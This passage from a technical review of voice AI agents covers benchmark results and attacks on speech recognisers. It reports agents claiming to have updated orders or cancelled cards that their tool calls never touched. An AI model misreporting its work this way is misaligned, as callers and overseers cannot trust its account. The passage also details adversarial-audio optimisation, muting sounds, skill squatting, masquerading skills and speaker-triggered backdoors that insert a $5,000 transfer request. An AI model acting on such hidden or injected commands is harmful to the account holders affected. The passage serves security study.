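Suppose that a customer named Camila calls under these rules and the recogniser writes "Kamila". The tool compares names with Soundex, which keeps the first letter and allows some differences in the rest, so "Kamila" fails. The agent can't determine which detail was wrong, and it asks for the account number again. This time the recogniser drops a digit, so both details are now wrong. After the second failure, the agent asks Camila to spell her name. The recogniser mistakes the letter C for T, and the agent uses its last attempt on "Tamila" and the faulty account number. The check has now locked out the account's owner, and the agent can only transfer her to a person.

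The tool could make this repair easier by naming the wrong detail, but that would also help an impostor, who could then guess the details one at a time. Agents often give this information away when they have it. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 3,300 simulated calls to eleven agents working for a fictional bank's card service. The agents passed all 33 calls in which the caller posed as a branch manager to bypass the identity check, but only 13 of 33 in which the caller tried to find out which detail had failed to match.

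Looser name matching also makes repair easier. In VAmoS Energy, 1,027 of 4,200 calls passed the identity check only because Soundex accepted a similar-sounding name. These included 336 of the roughly 1,140 successful calls. But looser matching also means an impostor no longer needs exactly the right name, though they would still need the account number and the further detail.

### The same tasks by text and by voice

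Ray and colleagues published τ-Voice in March 2026 to compare voice agents with text agents on the same 278 customer-service tasks, of which 114 are in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 in air travel. A language model writes the caller's words, and a synthesiser speaks them in one of seven voices. The caller and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so they can talk over each other. An agent passes a task only if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the caller everything the task requires.

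In the clean condition, callers had American accents and a quiet telephone line. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, gaps in the audio, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room.

| System | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, realistic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, by text | 85% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4.1, by text | 54% | Not applicable |
| xAI voice agent (December 2025) | 51% | 38% |
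| OpenAI gpt-realtime-1.5 (February 2026) | 49% | 35% |
| Google Gemini Live 2.5 Flash (December 2025) | 31% | 26% |

The gap between 85% and 51% is larger than the effect of speech alone. GPT-5 could reason at length before each reply, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or two. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, scored only three points higher in text than the best voice agent did with clean audio, so much of the gap may come from weaker reasoning.

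In separate tests on the retail tasks, accents lowered completion by an average of 10 percentage points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. Accents affected some agents much more than others. Completion fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench* that each accent also came with its own speaking style, so the test can't fully separate the two.

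### What went wrong in the failed calls

Two reviewers examined 91 failed τ-Voice calls and classified the first critical error in each. They chose tasks that text models could do but most voice agents failed with clean audio, and tasks that most voice agents passed with clean audio but failed with realistic audio.

| First critical error | Failed in clean audio | Failed in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
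| Agent: reasoning or procedure | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: missed speech or fell silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Ray and colleagues attribute 79% of the failures in clean audio and 90% of those in realistic audio to the agent rather than to the simulated caller. Transcription errors made up about a third of the agent's failures. Reasoning errors were slightly more common, so many of these calls would have failed even with perfect transcription.

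The reviewers found that authentication (the identity check) was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and a failed check blocked every later step. Some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts. The counts classify errors by type, not by stage of the call, so they don't show how many calls ended at authentication.

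### Identity checks in cascades and audio-native systems

The τ-Voice comparison covered only audio-native systems, but EVA-Bench, published in May 2026, also included cascades. Bogavelli and colleagues tested twelve systems on 213 tasks in airline service, healthcare staff administration and IT support, running each task five times. The seven cascades completed the identity check in 77% of calls on average. The three speech-to-speech systems, which take in and produce audio directly, averaged 88%, as did the two hybrids, which pair an audio-native model with a separate synthesiser.

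Much of this difference came from turn-taking. Many cascades failed to reply, and the call timed out. In five of the seven, more than half of these timeouts followed a turn of fewer than five words, often a short confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". Others followed spelled-out names or codes. Among calls that finished properly, the cascades' average rises to about 84% and the speech-to-speech systems' to 89%, which narrows the gap from 11 points to roughly 4. This comparison probably favors the cascades a little, because most of the silences occurred during the identity check and those difficult calls are excluded.

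Across the seven cascades, the share of names, dates and codes that the recogniser got right was closely correlated with the share of tasks completed (r = 0.93). Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the rest. A better language model can also complete more tasks from equally imperfect transcripts. Two cascades used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

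Accents and noise widened the gap between designs. When callers spoke with a French accent in a noisy café, the cascades' average task completion rate fell by 19 percentage points, while the speech-to-speech average stayed within 5 points of its clean score. That result comes from one synthetic French voice. In τ-Voice, two of the three audio-native agents scored 11 and 18 points lower on accented speech, so processing audio directly doesn't reliably protect a system from the effects of accents.

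### When the television becomes the caller

VAmoS Energy tested fourteen systems in September 2026. Callers made two to four requests, such as paying a bill and switching to paperless statements, and a call passed only if the agent handled all of them correctly. The systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of calls. As with joint goal accuracy, longer tasks are harder to pass under this measure. Agents completed 56% of calls with two requests but 24% of those with four, though the longer calls also contained different requests.

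The background made a much larger difference.

| Background | Calls completed, all systems |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Nine of the fourteen systems completed fewer than 5% of the calls with the television recording. Loudness alone can't explain this, because the software mixed in all three recordings at the same nominal level, well below that of ordinary speech, and street noise did no measurable harm. The television recording was a technology news programme with clear speech. In the call records, agents treated the broadcast as the caller, answering it or cancelling their own replies.

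Meyer and colleagues connected OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and turned off the noise filter in another product, Vapi, so better settings might have helped. But τ-Voice found a similar weakness. When its simulated callers said something like "hold on" to another person, Google's agent correctly ignored the remark 45% of the time, xAI's 21% and OpenAI's 10%.

A voice agent should act only on the words of the person it is serving. The news programme broke this rule by accident, without anyone using special sounds or knowing how the system worked. An attacker could try to do the same deliberately by playing instructions in the background. VAmoS Energy reports failed calls but no case in which the broadcast itself changed an account.

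The access gate offers only partial protection. Agents respected it in 99.0% of gradable calls, but a call also counts as respecting it if the agent never identified the caller, disclosed nothing and used no account tool. Once a caller has passed, the gate limits the agent to that customer's account but doesn't check who makes each later request, so someone speaking near a verified caller could use the caller's access.

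The gate also does not ensure that the agent makes the right changes. Agents made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8% of graded calls. An authorised caller can also pressure an agent into breaking a rule. In VAmoS Bench, agents had to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents passed only 1 of 33 calls. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions a similar result from SpeechGym, another test, in which an agent made an unauthorised change for an insistent caller.

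### When the agent says it is done

In one τ-Voice call, a simulated customer named Mei Patel, speaking from a busy street, asked Google's agent to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. Before she gave any personal details, the agent invented an email address and searched for it. The search failed. She couldn't remember her real email address, so she began to spell her name. The agent interrupted her after the first letter of her surname, but it pieced her name together correctly and found her account.

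The agent then corrected the house number in Patel's profile from 443 to 445. When she asked for the same correction on her orders, the agent said it had updated one of them, but it had not made the tool call to do so. It also never exchanged the puzzle, though she had agreed to the exchange. It made one of the four changes the task required. Patel thanked it and ended the call after three minutes.

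Meyer and colleagues compared what agents in VAmoS Bench said with the tools they had used and the results they had received. In at least 27 of the 1,290 failed checks, the agent claimed something that its tool calls or their results contradicted or didn't support. These cases came from ten of the eleven agents. In one, the agent said it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. The count is conservative because it includes only cases where the grader's explanation explicitly described the mismatch.

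Callers can also believe a task has succeeded even when the agent has made no explicit false claim. In VAmoS Energy, simulated callers judged that they had achieved their goal in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of these calls (54.2%) had failed. Some failures were less serious than a missing payment, since an agent could fail by leaving out a required figure. Because callers hear only the agent's assurance and can't see the account, their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the agent did the work.

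A voice agent may say a detail incorrectly even when it has recorded it correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues found that one synthesiser consistently read the airport code LAX as "LEX", and that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 left one digit out of a ten-digit identification number when reading it aloud. A customer hearing a new confirmation code cannot tell that a character is missing.

### Simulated callers and newer models

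Simulated callers let researchers repeat the same call across many systems, but they differ from real customers. The callers in τ-Voice are unusually patient and have perfect memories. They read the agent's words as text, so they can't mishear them. Their synthetic voices may be easier to understand than real speech. But a real customer might notice a problem and find a better way to explain it, so the scores could be too high or too low.

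The simulated callers also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues reran 12% of the calls in a check of four systems, almost always because the caller had departed from its instructions. Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls in VAmoS Energy, including 305 in which the caller had departed from its script. In many of these 305, the caller hung up on Vapi while the agent was using a tool, despite instructions to wait. Excluding the 402 calls raised overall completion only slightly, from 27.2% to 29.1%. The grader in both VAmoS tests is also a language model and can misjudge a call.

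In a later update, Ray and colleagues reported that the best voice score on τ-Voice had risen from 30% (an OpenAI model from August 2025) to 67% (xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, from April 2026). Scores also depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same Grok model 52.1%, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 39.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 37.7%.

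A high score on τ-Voice doesn't guarantee success on harder calls. The next version of the Grok model, Think Fast 2.0, led VAmoS Energy in September 2026 with 44.7%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 at 39.2%. A newer model, Grok Voice 3.0, outscored OpenAI's and Google's models on a general speech-to-speech index in October, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026), but none of the other tests described here included it.

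## Attacks that make the recogniser or the assistant misunderstand

The misheard payment and the failed identity checks described so far were accidents. An attacker can cause similar errors on purpose, either by crafting a sound that the recogniser transcribes differently from what people hear or by exploiting mistakes the system already makes. For instance, the attacker can give a malicious service a name that the recogniser often writes in place of a genuine service's name.

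### How a small change to the sound changes the transcript

Adversarial audio is sound altered so that a model interprets it as the attacker wants while people hear something else or nothing. Attackers usually find it by solving an optimisation problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, give a version that simplifies to

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

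Here x is the original recording, δ is the change, f is the recogniser and t is the transcript that the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the recogniser's output is close to t. The limit ε keeps the change small, so that a listener hears little difference. For the payment request, x would be the recording of the caller saying "Send fifty pounds to Leicester Gym", and t would be the same sentence with "fifteen" instead of "fifty".

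An attacker with a copy of the recogniser can calculate how the loss would change if each measurement in the recording moved slightly up or down. The attacker then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. A second of audio contains thousands of measurements, so many tiny changes can together have a large effect on the transcript.

This is a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses t. An untargeted attack aims only to make the transcript wrong, so it raises the loss for the true words. A white-box attack assumes full access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but can send the system many slightly different recordings and learn from the results, or craft the sound on another model (a surrogate) and hope it also works on the target. In a universal attack, one δ works on many recordings, so the attacker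 doesn't need to know what the user will say.

The limit ε is only a rough guide to what people notice. A loud tone can hide quieter ones close to it in frequency, so some attackers confine their changes to places where the original speech will mask them.

### From garbled commands to hidden ones

*Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) showed that devices would carry out commands disguised as noise that people could not easily understand. The method kept the acoustic features that a recogniser measures and discarded much of what makes speech intelligible to a listener.

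*DolphinAttack* (2017) made commands inaudible by moving them above the range of human hearing. It relied on a flaw in microphones, whose output contains a faint copy of the incoming signal multiplied by itself. When two tones too high to hear enter the microphone, this multiplication creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, which can fall in the range of speech. The recogniser then transcribes the command correctly, so improving its accuracy would not help. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, put the range of the ultrasound attack at 1.75 metres. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) tested near-ultrasonic sound against speech-driven language models at various distances, angles and noise levels.

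In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner hid a chosen transcript inside an ordinary recording by solving the optimisation problem above. According to *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018), they had a 100% success rate against Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser. Their attack was white-box, and they gave the recogniser the altered recording as a file rather than playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. The attacker also had to calculate a separate change for each recording, and could do so only after the speaker had finished.

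Universal attacks removed this last requirement. The recogniser Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it predicts a special end marker. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a short sound that would make this marker the most likely first output, whatever speech came next. If a is the sound and x₁, x₂ and so on are training recordings, the aim is to

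maximise P(end marker first | a, then x₁) × P(end marker first | a, then x₂) × …

The resulting sound lasts less than a second and probably resembles a burst of static. Raina and colleagues made one for each of eight versions of Whisper, and it produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of test recordings. A random sound of the same length had no such effect. The recordings that still produced a transcript were mostly long, and even those transcripts lost an average of 85% of their words with the tiny version of Whisper and 42% with the medium one. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) found that an attacker could make the sound less audible and keep most of its effect on smaller versions of Whisper.

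### What survives a room

An attack that relies on a precise pattern of tiny changes to a sound can easily fail when the sound is played through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker, room and microphone all alter the sound. Some frequencies fade, walls add echoes, and the recogniser may divide the sound into frames at points the attacker did not expect.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised one change across more than 700 simulated rooms at once. A portable speaker then played each altered recording ten times to a laptop. The best version produced the exact chosen transcript in four of the ten playbacks, and on average 9% of the words were wrong. Versions made without the room simulation never succeeded. The best version took 11.5 hours to compute, and people could still hear the change as noise.

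Making a transcript wrong is easier than choosing what it will contain. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, describe an untargeted attack that doesn't add noise to the recording. It converts the speech into a more abstract representation of its sounds, alters that, and synthesises new speech from the result:

altered audio = V(E(x) + δ),

where E is the encoder that produces the representation and V is the synthesiser. They crafted the audio on the small version of Whisper, where it raised the word error rate (WER) from about 5% to 75%. The same audio gave a WER of 53% on the large version and about 40% on two recognisers with a different design.

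The attack also withstood defences that had worked against earlier attacks. Training the recogniser on attacked audio cut WER under the muting attack from over 99% to about 6%, but WER under the new attack stayed at 67% or more. These results show a security problem only to the extent that people still hear the original words. The method penalises abrupt changes and high-frequency noise but does not directly measure what a listener would understand.

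Attacking live speech is harder because the attacker must prepare the sound before the speaker says the words it will disrupt. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a language model to predict the next words from those already spoken, and a second model to shape the noise based on that prediction. The noise had a hundredth of the energy of the speech. It raised the WER of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%, while ordinary white noise at the same level had almost no effect.

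That figure assumes the noise is ready instantly, but the system needed about 0.6 seconds to produce it. With delays of half a second or one second, WER was between 11% and 21%. Giving the noise generator a transcript of the upcoming words usually made the attack weaker, so the accuracy of its guesses seems to matter less than one would expect. The noise had little effect on Whisper, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Xie and colleagues added the noise to recordings digitally and did not test it in a room.

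### What works on commercial systems

In 2023, Wang and colleagues repeated several published attacks on commercial products. They uploaded the audio to online transcription services and also played it from a loudspeaker to voice assistants. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts on each system.

| Attack | Files sent to Google, Amazon and Microsoft services | Playback to Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Bixby and Cortana |
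|---|---|---|
| Hidden Voice Commands | 9, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 |
| Devil's Whisper (commands hidden in music) | 10, 2, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| SMACK (altered rhythm and intonation) | 8, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 3, 0, 1 |

Two of the attacks worked well on uploaded files, but all three did much worse when played through the air. Devil's Whisper, published in 2020, originally succeeded against Google Home, Cortana and the Echo, according to *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025). Three years later it failed in all 50 attempts. The assistants recognised a plain spoken command mixed into the same music at the same power, so loud music was not the reason. Wang and colleagues suspect that the devices clean up the sound before recognition and remove the small changes that the attack depends on.

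Hidden Voice Commands worked on uploaded files partly because the recognisers could use context to complete long phrases from partial evidence. However, they recognised none of the garbled wake words. An automatic measure of intelligibility also indicated that people might make out some of the supposedly hidden commands.

These samples are small, and a repeated attack can fail because the testers reproduced it imperfectly. Other researchers report much stronger results. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a 100% success rate on both online services and commercial devices, using a method that sends them no test recordings beforehand. The history of Devil's Whisper is a reason to repeat such tests on later versions of the products.

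Online transcription services remain easier targets than devices in a room. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) altered speech to keep it private from automatic transcription, and the method worked against all four commercial services tested. The services received the recordings directly, much as an agent that processes uploaded voice messages would.

### Changing one slot

An attacker who wants to affect a payment could try to plant a whole command, or wait for a real request and change one word in it. Changing one word usually requires a smaller shift in the recogniser's scores.

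Suppose that the recogniser scores "fifty" at 0.6 and "fifteen" at 0.4 when the caller speaks. To reverse the order, the attacker has to improve the odds of "fifteen" by a factor of just over 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Now suppose that the attacker wants a completely different sentence, and that its score given the caller's actual speech is one in a billion. The factor is then

0.6 / 0.000000001 = 600 million.

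These numbers are invented, and they don't directly measure how much the sound must change. But published attacks show a similar pattern. *PhantomSound* (2023) needed about 300 queries to a commercial system to make a transcript wrong and about 1,500 to produce one the attacker chose. SMACK, the most successful of the three attacks on Google Home and Siri, can produce only transcripts that sound similar to the real words. Another attack, TransAudio, is designed to delete, insert or replace individual words, but it succeeded only about 30% of the time on online services.

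The caller also completes several steps for the attacker. By the time the caller says "fifty", they have opened the session, passed the identity check and asked for a payment. An attacker planting a complete command would have to complete these steps or find a session that is already open.

However, the attacker has to change the right word at the right moment, which is simple in a prepared recording but difficult in live speech. The easiest change may also be useless to the attacker. Turning £50 into £15 inconveniences the caller and the gym but pays nobody else. A thief would want to change the payee, but the bank would reject most new names because they wouldn't be on its list of saved payees.

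### Names that sound alike

The second route uses ordinary speech. In 2018, Amazon's Alexa had more than 23,000 skills, third-party voice applications that run on their developers' servers. Users opened a skill by saying its name. Until April 2017, they had to enable a skill before opening it, but Amazon then removed this step, so a misheard name could open an unfamiliar skill immediately.

Kumar and colleagues measured how predictable Alexa's errors were. They took recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times, which produced 572,319 transcriptions. Alexa got 68.9% of them right. For 24 of the words, it was wrong more than half the time and made the same mistake in more than half of those cases. Eight of these words had a homophone, such as "sail", which sounds like "sale". For ten others, the usual mistake differed from the true word by one speech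 sound, as with "coal" and "call".

In a skill squatting attack, someone registers a skill under a word that the recogniser confuses with the name users say. Kumar and colleagues used half of their speakers to find 27 pairs of confusable words and tested them on the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the pairs, and every time for "coal" and "call". But a transcription error doesn't always lead to the wrong skill. Alexa usually transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" when the word was spoken alone, yet it never opened the "Boyle" skill when speakers asked for "boil".

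Some errors were more common among particular groups, which would let an attacker choose victims by how they speak. The recogniser transcribed "pal" as "pow" 65.9% of the time for speakers from the Midland region of the United States, compared with 37.7% for speakers overall. Success rates were significantly different in the targeted group for 8 of 11 attacks aimed at a region and 10 of 12 aimed at men or women.

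An attacker doesn't need recordings of every target name. Kumar and colleagues used the pattern of confused sounds to predict errors in 12,869 new words, and Alexa made the predicted error in 3,606 of them. They also found 381 pairs of confusable names already in Alexa's store. One reviewer of a skill about the band Phish, for example, complained of hearing facts about fish. None of these pairs was clearly deliberate. Kumar and colleagues ran all their attacks in a private test environment, so the results don't show how often the public would have opened the wrong skill.

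Phrases that sound like the wake word can also wake an assistant. Wang and colleagues found some that woke an Echo, a Google Home or Siri in every attempt, though people might also have mistaken them for the real wake word.

The payment example has a similar weakness. If a payment service let callers pay any registered business by name, someone could register a business called "Lester Jim". Whenever the recogniser made its usual mistake, the payee lookup that caught the error earlier would find a match, and the new business could receive money meant for the gym.

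### Correct words, wrong meaning

An assistant can open the wrong skill even when it has recognised every word. Zhang and colleagues found that Alexa and Google Assistant chose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the request. A user who said "open sleep sounds please" could therefore get a skill called "sleep sounds please" instead of "sleep sounds".

In a survey of 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, more than 85% said they used natural phrases like this one, and about 28% said they had opened a skill by mistake. In tests on ten Alexa skills, a second skill with "please", "the" or "app" added to the name captured requests meant for the original in all ten cases, and one with "my" added did so in seven. Google Assistant resisted all of these additions except "app", but misspelling "my" and "please" in the registered name got past its protection every time.

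Zhang and colleagues also published four harmless skills with names related to a popular sleep-sounds skill, and a fifth with an unrelated name. On average, each user immediately quit the first four between 0.33 and 0.73 times, depending on the skill, compared with 0.06 times for the fifth. This suggests that many users had meant to open something else. The evidence is stronger than a laboratory test because these were ordinary customers using their own speakers.

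People also make mistakes that an attacker can predict. *SkillFence* (2022) gives the example of a user who wants "the true bank skill" but asks for "the truth bank skill". Even if the recogniser transcribes this correctly, the assistant will open whatever skill has that name. LipFuzzer, a testing tool from 2019, looked for such cases by generating plausible variations of a spoken command and checking whether an assistant misinterpreted them.

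Bispham studied two ways of hiding a command in speech that people can hear clearly. Nonsense attacks, which she tested on Google Assistant, used strings of meaningless words that the recogniser turned into a real command. Missense attacks, which she tested on Alexa, used sentences that meant something unrelated to a listener but that the language-understanding component matched to a command. She also tested human listeners, because these attacks stay hidden only if people and machines interpret the sound differently. A filter for unusual noise might miss both attacks, because both can consist of clear speech.

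### Skills that pretend to stop

Once a malicious skill is open, it can impersonate other parts of the assistant, an attack Zhang and colleagues call voice masquerading. It works because the assistant passes the user's words to the running skill, including some meant for the assistant itself.

In one version, a user asks the running skill to open a different one. The assistants in the study didn't support this, but about a quarter of the owners surveyed had tried it. A malicious skill can pretend to switch and then ask for whatever information the other skill would need, such as a home address.

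In another version, the skill pretends to close by saying "Goodbye", then stays silent and keeps listening. Most owners would have had little reason to doubt it, because 78% relied mainly on the assistant's speech or silence, rather than its light, to tell whether a skill had stopped. An explicit command didn't always close the skill, because Alexa enforced "exit" but passed "stop" to the skill, which was supposed to close itself. Among Alexa users, 91% said "stop" and only 14% said "exit".

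Google Assistant marked changes between skills with a spoken phrase and special sounds. Zhang and colleagues recorded these signals and had their own skill play them, and participants in the study couldn't tell the difference. Users therefore can't rely on such signals to know which skill is speaking if any skill can reproduce them.

### Devices that obey their own loudspeaker

Most attacks through the air need a separate loudspeaker near the victim's device, but the "Alexa versus Alexa" attack, published in 2022, used the device's own loudspeaker. Amazon Echo speakers could recognise commands in audio they were playing, so an attacker who got a speaker to play a prepared recording, for example through an internet radio station, could give it commands from anywhere.

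This also avoids much of the uncertainty that weakened Protopopov's attack, because the distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone never changes. But the device has an exact copy of what it is playing, so its software could in principle compare that copy with the incoming sound and refuse any command that appears in both.

### What the vendors changed

Amazon and Google acknowledged the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues reported, and Kumar and colleagues disclosed theirs to Amazon. Both teams recommended comparing the pronunciation of each new skill name with those already in the store. Zhang and colleagues built a scanner to do this, and it flagged 4,718 of 19,670 Alexa skills as having a squatting risk. With so many skills flagged, a strict ban on similar names would have been difficult, since many developers had chosen theirs innocently.

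Checking a skill before publication also doesn't prevent later changes. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a developer could change a skill's behaviour after approval, because the code ran on the developer's server. Three years later, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a study of 90,194 Alexa skills, found that this was still possible and that someone could publish a skill under any company's name. In 2022, although the problem had been acknowledged, *SkillFence* still described Alexa as enabling a skill automatically when a user asked for it by name.

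The assistants in these studies matched requests to names by fixed rules. An added "please" may be less likely to mislead a language model that chooses between tools, but similar names would still be a problem wherever the transcript is the only evidence of which service the caller meant.

### What happens at the next turn

A false value may not survive the rest of the conversation. If an attack changes the gym's name, the payee lookup may fail and the agent will ask again. If it changes the amount, the agent may read the amount back and give the caller a chance to object. The attacker then has to succeed repeatedly. With Protopopov's best result of four successes in ten, and assuming that each attempt is independent, the probability of changing the same value twice in a row is

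0.4 × 0.4 = 16%,

and for three times in a row it is 6.4%.

However, if nobody mentions the amount again, one successful attack is enough, because the tracker carries the false value forward. The agent can also make the error harder to correct by repeating it, as in the tests with Mandarin names. A tracker that combines evidence across turns may give too much weight to one false value with a high confidence score.

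An attacker could also target a caller's correction. Suppose the agent says "Sending fifteen pounds" and the caller replies "No, fifty". A muting attack on that reply would leave the wrong amount in place, and the attacker would not have to choose any new words. Raina and colleagues' attack failed mainly on long recordings, so a short correction would be a good target. The attack would succeed if the agent treated silence as consent, but not if it asked again after an empty transcript.

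Skill squatting gives the attacker more control over later turns than altering a slot in a genuine bank's system, because the attacker writes the skill's replies. When only a slot is altered, the bank's agent still chooses the reply and might reveal the change. A malicious skill can repeat every detail correctly, thank the caller and keep the information, so its confirmation offers no protection.

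None of the experiments above reports joint goal accuracy (JGA) or follows an altered value through later turns. Liao et al., Xie et al. and Protopopov et al. scored transcripts. Wang et al. counted the commands that a device carried out, while Kumar et al. and Zhang et al. checked which skill opened. To find out how attacks affect the dialogue state, researchers could run the same conversations with and without an attack and compare every slot after each turn, including turns in which the caller tries to correct a mistake.

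Word error rate (WER) is a poor substitute for such a test because an attack scores higher the more words the recogniser gets wrong. Scrambling the whole payment request would produce a high WER, but the agent would probably ask the caller to repeat it. Changing only "fifty" to "fifteen" would produce a much lower WER, and the request would still look normal.

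## Tampered recognisers that rewrite a chosen speaker's words

An attacker who tampers with a recogniser before users install it can make the model itself produce the wrong words, without having to craft a sound that misleads it. In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London showed that a tampered recogniser can transcribe most people normally while altering the words of one chosen person.

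### Sounds that switch on hidden behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For a recogniser f, a recording x and a trigger t, the attacker wants

f(x) = the correct transcript, but f(x with t) = the attacker's text.

An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the recordings and changes their transcripts, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the altered transcripts while learning its ordinary task. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points out that developers often crowdsource speech recordings, so a malicious contributor could upload poisoned ones.

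Many earlier attacks used an added sound, such as an ultrasonic tone, as the trigger. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) uses sounds that would seem normal in a factory. In its scenario, a developer downloads a poisoned set of spoken commands to adapt Whisper for a robotic vehicle. The sound of a car horn or a reversing forklift then makes the recogniser write a command that nobody gave. With enough poisoned data, the triggers worked about 90% of the time when played just before or after speech, and the word error rate (WER) on ordinary commands barely changed.

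A defender can try to remove an added trigger sound. Bartolini and colleagues tried a voice activity detector, which keeps speech and discards other sounds. It almost eliminated two of their triggers, but a car horn after speech still worked about 60% of the time. With the worst settings, the filter also raised WER from about 1% to 9.5%. In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv (2026) instead disturb each incoming recording to check for a trigger, then try to clean the suspicious ones.

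Filtering works less well when the trigger is a quality of the speech itself. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, trained three audio-native models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Background noise worked as a trigger 89% of the time, but only 1% of the time when voice activity detection was used as a filter. Altered speaking speed and emotion worked every time without the filter, and 83% and 76% of the time with it.

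A particular voice can also be a trigger. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) describes an earlier attack, VSVC, that used voice conversion to link the timbre of a voice to a chosen output. The attacker still had to convert speech into that voice when using the model.

### One person's voice as the trigger

Krčo and colleagues removed that last requirement. Their attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a new use. This could come through a compromised supplier, a malicious insider or a poisoned training step. The attacker also needs recordings of the target, which are easy to find for a politician, journalist or chief executive. After that, the attacker has no access to the live audio and doesn't need any, because the backdoor activates when the target speaks:

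f(x) = altered text if the target is speaking, and the correct transcript otherwise.

A recogniser retains information about who is speaking, even though normal training encourages it to ignore this, since the same words should produce the same text in any voice. Krčo and colleagues could distinguish the target from other people with about 98% accuracy using the output of the recogniser's last encoder layer.

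The method trains the model in two phases. The first teaches it to identify many different speakers, which makes speaker identity easier for it to use. The second pairs the target's speech with altered transcripts and other people's speech with correct ones, so the model learns to change its output only for the target.

Skipping the first phase had little effect on how often the model replaced the target's words with a fixed phrase, but it made the tampering less selective. WER on ordinary audiobook speech was 5.4% instead of 4.2%, and the model wrongly produced the phrase for 2.5% of other people's clips instead of none.

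Krčo and colleagues also copied one late encoder layer from a model trained in both phases into a model trained only in the second phase. They tested this on 16 recordings where only the two-phase model had produced the attacker's phrase. With the copied layer, the second-phase model produced the phrase on 12 of them, which is good evidence that the speaker information helps cause the behaviour.

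Two minutes of the target's real speech were enough for the attack when the researchers added speech from a voice-cloning tool. The cloned speech raised the attack's success rate on one recogniser from 73% to 90%, and increasing the real speech to six minutes added only one more point. They measured success on real recordings from sessions they had not used in training.

### Replacing, reversing and adding words

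The researchers trained models to alter transcripts in three ways. These are the results for Whisper-medium with the actor Judi Dench as the target. The false positive rate is the share of other people's clips that the model altered in the same way.

| Effect | What the transcript contains | Success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A fixed phrase instead of the speaker's words | 90.2% | 1.7% |
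| Reversed meaning | The speaker's words, with a "not" added or removed | 35.0% | 1.6% |
| Added instruction | The speaker's words, then a request to transfer $5,000 | 93.2% | 1.7% |

Replacement would be the easiest to notice in a conversation, because the agent would receive something unrelated to the request. Reversing the meaning is subtler because the result can still be an ordinary request, as when "Don't pay Leicester Gym" becomes "Do pay Leicester Gym".

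Reversal is also harder to train because the model has to find where to make the change in each new sentence. The 35% figure is based only on sentences in which a "not" could be added or removed, and it fell to 12.6% without the first training phase. The reversal version also did the most damage to ordinary transcription. On FLEURS, a public speech collection not used in training, WER rose from 6.7% to 19.7%.

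An added instruction leaves the caller's own words in place, so an agent could carry out both the real request and the false one, and the caller would hear the answer they expected.

### Results by model and by voice

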